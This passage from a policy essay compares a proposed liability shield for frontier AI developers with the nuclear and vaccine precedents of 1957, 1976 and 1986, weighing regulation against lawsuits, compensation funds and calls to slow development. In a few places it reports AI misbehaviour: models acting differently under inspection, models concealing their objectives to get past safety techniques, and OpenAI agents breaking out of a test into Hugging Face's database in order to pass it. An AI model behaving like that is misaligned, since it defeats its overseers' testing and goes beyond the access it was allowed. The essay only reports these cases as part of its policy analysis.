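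The comparison with 1957 is closer than it may seem, because the Atomic Energy Commission had no comprehensive safety standards for reactors either. But the commission could refuse a license, and a reactor doesn't behave differently during an inspection, as an AI model might. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." If the developer expects testing to get harder, an outside agency with less access will probably struggle more.

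A court judges harm that has already happened, which is easier than predicting it, even if jurors would understand these systems no better than regulators do. Under strict liability, the court also does not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which in Shavell's analysis favors liability over regulation.

Khan warns Congress against overriding state AI laws before the federal tests that would replace them exist, since that could leave a period with neither. If Congress granted a liability shield now, it would likewise remove the pressure of lawsuits years before regulators could apply their own.

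### Tracing the harm and paying for it

Investigators can trace some AI harm easily. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in 2026 and into Hugging Face's database, OpenAI could report what they had done and why. Pringle writes that they were trying to pass the test. Chat records can likewise show what a model told a user, but not whether the user would have come to harm anyway. The same problem made the claims about DTP and brain damage so hard to settle. No one could yet write an AI version of the Vaccine Injury Table.

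Everyday injuries would be easier to pay for than a catastrophe. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $670 million a year at its third-quarter rate, about twice what the vaccine compensation fund spent in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the levy would take 30 years to build up $20 billion for a catastrophe.

Developers' defenders can fairly argue that the worst losses would exceed any company's assets, as they did for utilities, but that is a reason to require insurance or a shared fund, not to reduce what the developer owes. A cap would also protect a rich developer more than a small utility that would have gone bankrupt anyway. If Congress copied today's nuclear cap of $16.3 billion, Anthropic could lose at most an eighth of the cash it held in October. The $800 billion of computing commitments complicates this comparison, because suppliers might compete with victims for that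 cash after a disaster.

### When slower development is the aim

Nuclear firms and vaccine makers threatened to withhold something that Congress wanted quickly. A developer that warns that liability would slow AI down is threatening a slowdown that several lab leaders asked for in 2026. In September, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed (Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model. Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, would find it awkward to tell Congress that lawsuits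 must not slow AI development.

The lab leaders could reply that they want a different kind of slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants governments and companies to set the pace together. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic won't slow down alone, beyond letting in outside evaluators. Liability partly addresses the concern about slowing down alone, since it applies to every developer that sells in the United States, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese lab that stays out of the US market.

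A better reply is that lawsuits would slow the wrong things. People sue over injuries that have happened, so the pressure falls mainly on products in wide use, such as chatbots and medical tools. A dangerous training run inside a lab gives no one grounds to sue unless something escapes. Ordinary liability is therefore unlikely to slow the most advanced research while keeping useful products coming, and a legislator who wants that would need rules like the ones Amodei proposes. This supports adding regulation but gives no reason to remove liability.

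Some people who oppose a slowdown don't want a shield either. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, told the labs to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." He prefers liability to regulatory approval because it lets companies release products without asking permission. So developers would have trouble finding allies for a shield among those who want regulation or those who fear it.

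The threat could still work on legislators who worry most about China, and in September Cruz was helping to write a bill on catastrophic risk. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, after an election in which voters showed they were "unhappy about AI" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Republican senator Josh Hawley also plans a bill to make AI companies liable. In 1957 even Holifield, the shield's main opponent on the Joint Committee, wanted reactors sooner, whereas a developer making the same threat in 2027 would face many legislators who would be happy to wait.

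### The four cases compared

| Condition | Nuclear power, 1957 | Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance fell short | Yes, by billions of dollars in the worst case | Yes, insurers refused to cover the makers | Partly; Connaught lost its cover, then found some | Yes, for catastrophes |
| Firms left or stayed out | Threatened to; some had been willing to wait | Made vaccine but would not bottle or sell it | Two of three national DTP sellers stopped taking orders; one returned | No; they invested heavily and kept releasing models |
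| Government wanted the product and had no other supplier | Wanted it, but could have built reactors itself | Yes, if it wanted the vaccine before winter | Largely; new capacity would have taken years | Wants it, but has at least five developers to choose from |
| Regulator could judge safety first | Partly, and could refuse a license | Partly; trials were too small to catch rare harm | Mostly, except for rare side effects | Not for the worst risks, and federal testing is voluntary |
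| Harm could be traced and counted | Large accidents yes, later cancers with difficulty | Yes across the population, less surely for one patient | Some injuries yes; brain damage was in dispute | Sometimes |
| Someone could pay victims | Insurers and the government, up to $560 million | The government, without a cap | A tax on each dose | Developers could pay for ordinary harm; no fund exists for a catastrophe |
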